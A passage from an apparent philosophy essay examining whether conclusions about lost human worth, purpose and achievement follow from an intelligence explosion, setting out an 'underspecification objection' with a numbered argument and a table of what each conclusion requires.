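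A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. An astronomer's warning that an asteroid will hit the Earth resembles a prophecy of fire from the sky, but we can check it by calculating the asteroid's orbit. Whether machines can build better machines is also a question of evidence, whatever anyone hopes. And comparing a belief to religion discredits it only for people who already think religion is false.

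People who place religious hopes in superintelligence have reason to check whether they have also borrowed a religious assumption. In many religions God is good as well as all-powerful, so believers can trust that God's plans are for the best. The definition of superintelligence does not include goodness. Someone who trusts a superintelligence in the same way is assuming that great intelligence brings benevolence, as Yudkowsky did before he changed his mind.

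### The underspecification objection

According to Thorstad, a singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that this will lead to a break in human history. A hypothesis could do all of this without saying whether the machines would feel anything or do what people asked. The underspecification objection is that "intelligence explosion" is too loosely defined for conclusions about value to follow from it:

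1. A conclusion about value follows from an event only if the description of the event includes every fact that the conclusion depends on.
2. The definition of an intelligence explosion leaves open what scale measures intelligence, whether its growth has a limit, how rapid the rise is, and whether the machines are conscious or obedient.
3. Conclusions about human worth and purpose depend on some of these facts.
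4. So those conclusions do not follow from an intelligence explosion alone, even with a true evaluative premise.

The objection does not imply that an explosion is impossible, and a defender can answer it by supplying the missing facts. The table lists what each conclusion would need if we grant its evaluative premise:

| Conclusion | One scale of intelligence? | Unlimited growth? | Speed? | Conscious machines? | Obedient machines? | Would it stand if machines outdid people slowly? |
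|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of essence | Yes, for reason | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lower worth | Yes, for mental capacity | No | No | On most views | No | Yes |
| Lower cosmic significance | No | No | No | On most views | No | Yes |
| Loss of purpose | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of achievement | No | No | No | No | Only for the loss of being needed | Yes |
| Harm from suddenness | No | No | Yes | No | Only for permanent mistakes | Mostly no |

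None of the conclusions depends on the answer to Hutter's question of whether intelligence has a ceiling, provided that any ceiling is far enough above human intelligence.

Only the harm caused by sudden change depends on how fast intelligence grows. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Hardly anyone would call that an explosion, but people at the end of it would have just as much reason to ask what was left for them to do as if the growth had been fast. So his case against explosive growth, even if fully correct, would not remove the worry about human purpose.

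People can lose achievements to machines that lack general intelligence. Lee Sedol lost his place at the top to a program that could only play Go, and machines that could only calculate made William Shanks's table of reciprocals much less useful.

The objection succeeds against the claim that humans would matter less just because machines were far more intelligent. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* notes that Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Intelligence also may not lie on a single scale. Anyone who ranks machines above people therefore has to say which abilities determine the ranking and why they matter morally.

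The objection also succeeds against the claim that an explosion would leave people with nothing to do. That claim holds only if the machines work for us. If they pursued their own ends, any human survivors might still have a lot to do, such as finding food or negotiating with the machines for land.

A defender could reply that a vague event can support a definite conclusion. The prediction "There will be a war" gives no place or date, but it implies that people will suffer, because people suffer in every war. Similarly, Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that no human would be the best at any intellectual activity, whether or not the machine was conscious or obedient. That would be a loss for the few people who are now the best at one, but this conclusion is much weaker than most of those in the table.

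Some of those conclusions are also hard to reconcile. The claim that people would have less worth usually depends on machines being conscious and mattering more than people do, while the claim that people would lose their purpose depends on machines doing whatever people want. Someone who accepts both is imagining beings who matter more than we do and who spend their time, perhaps happily, serving us.
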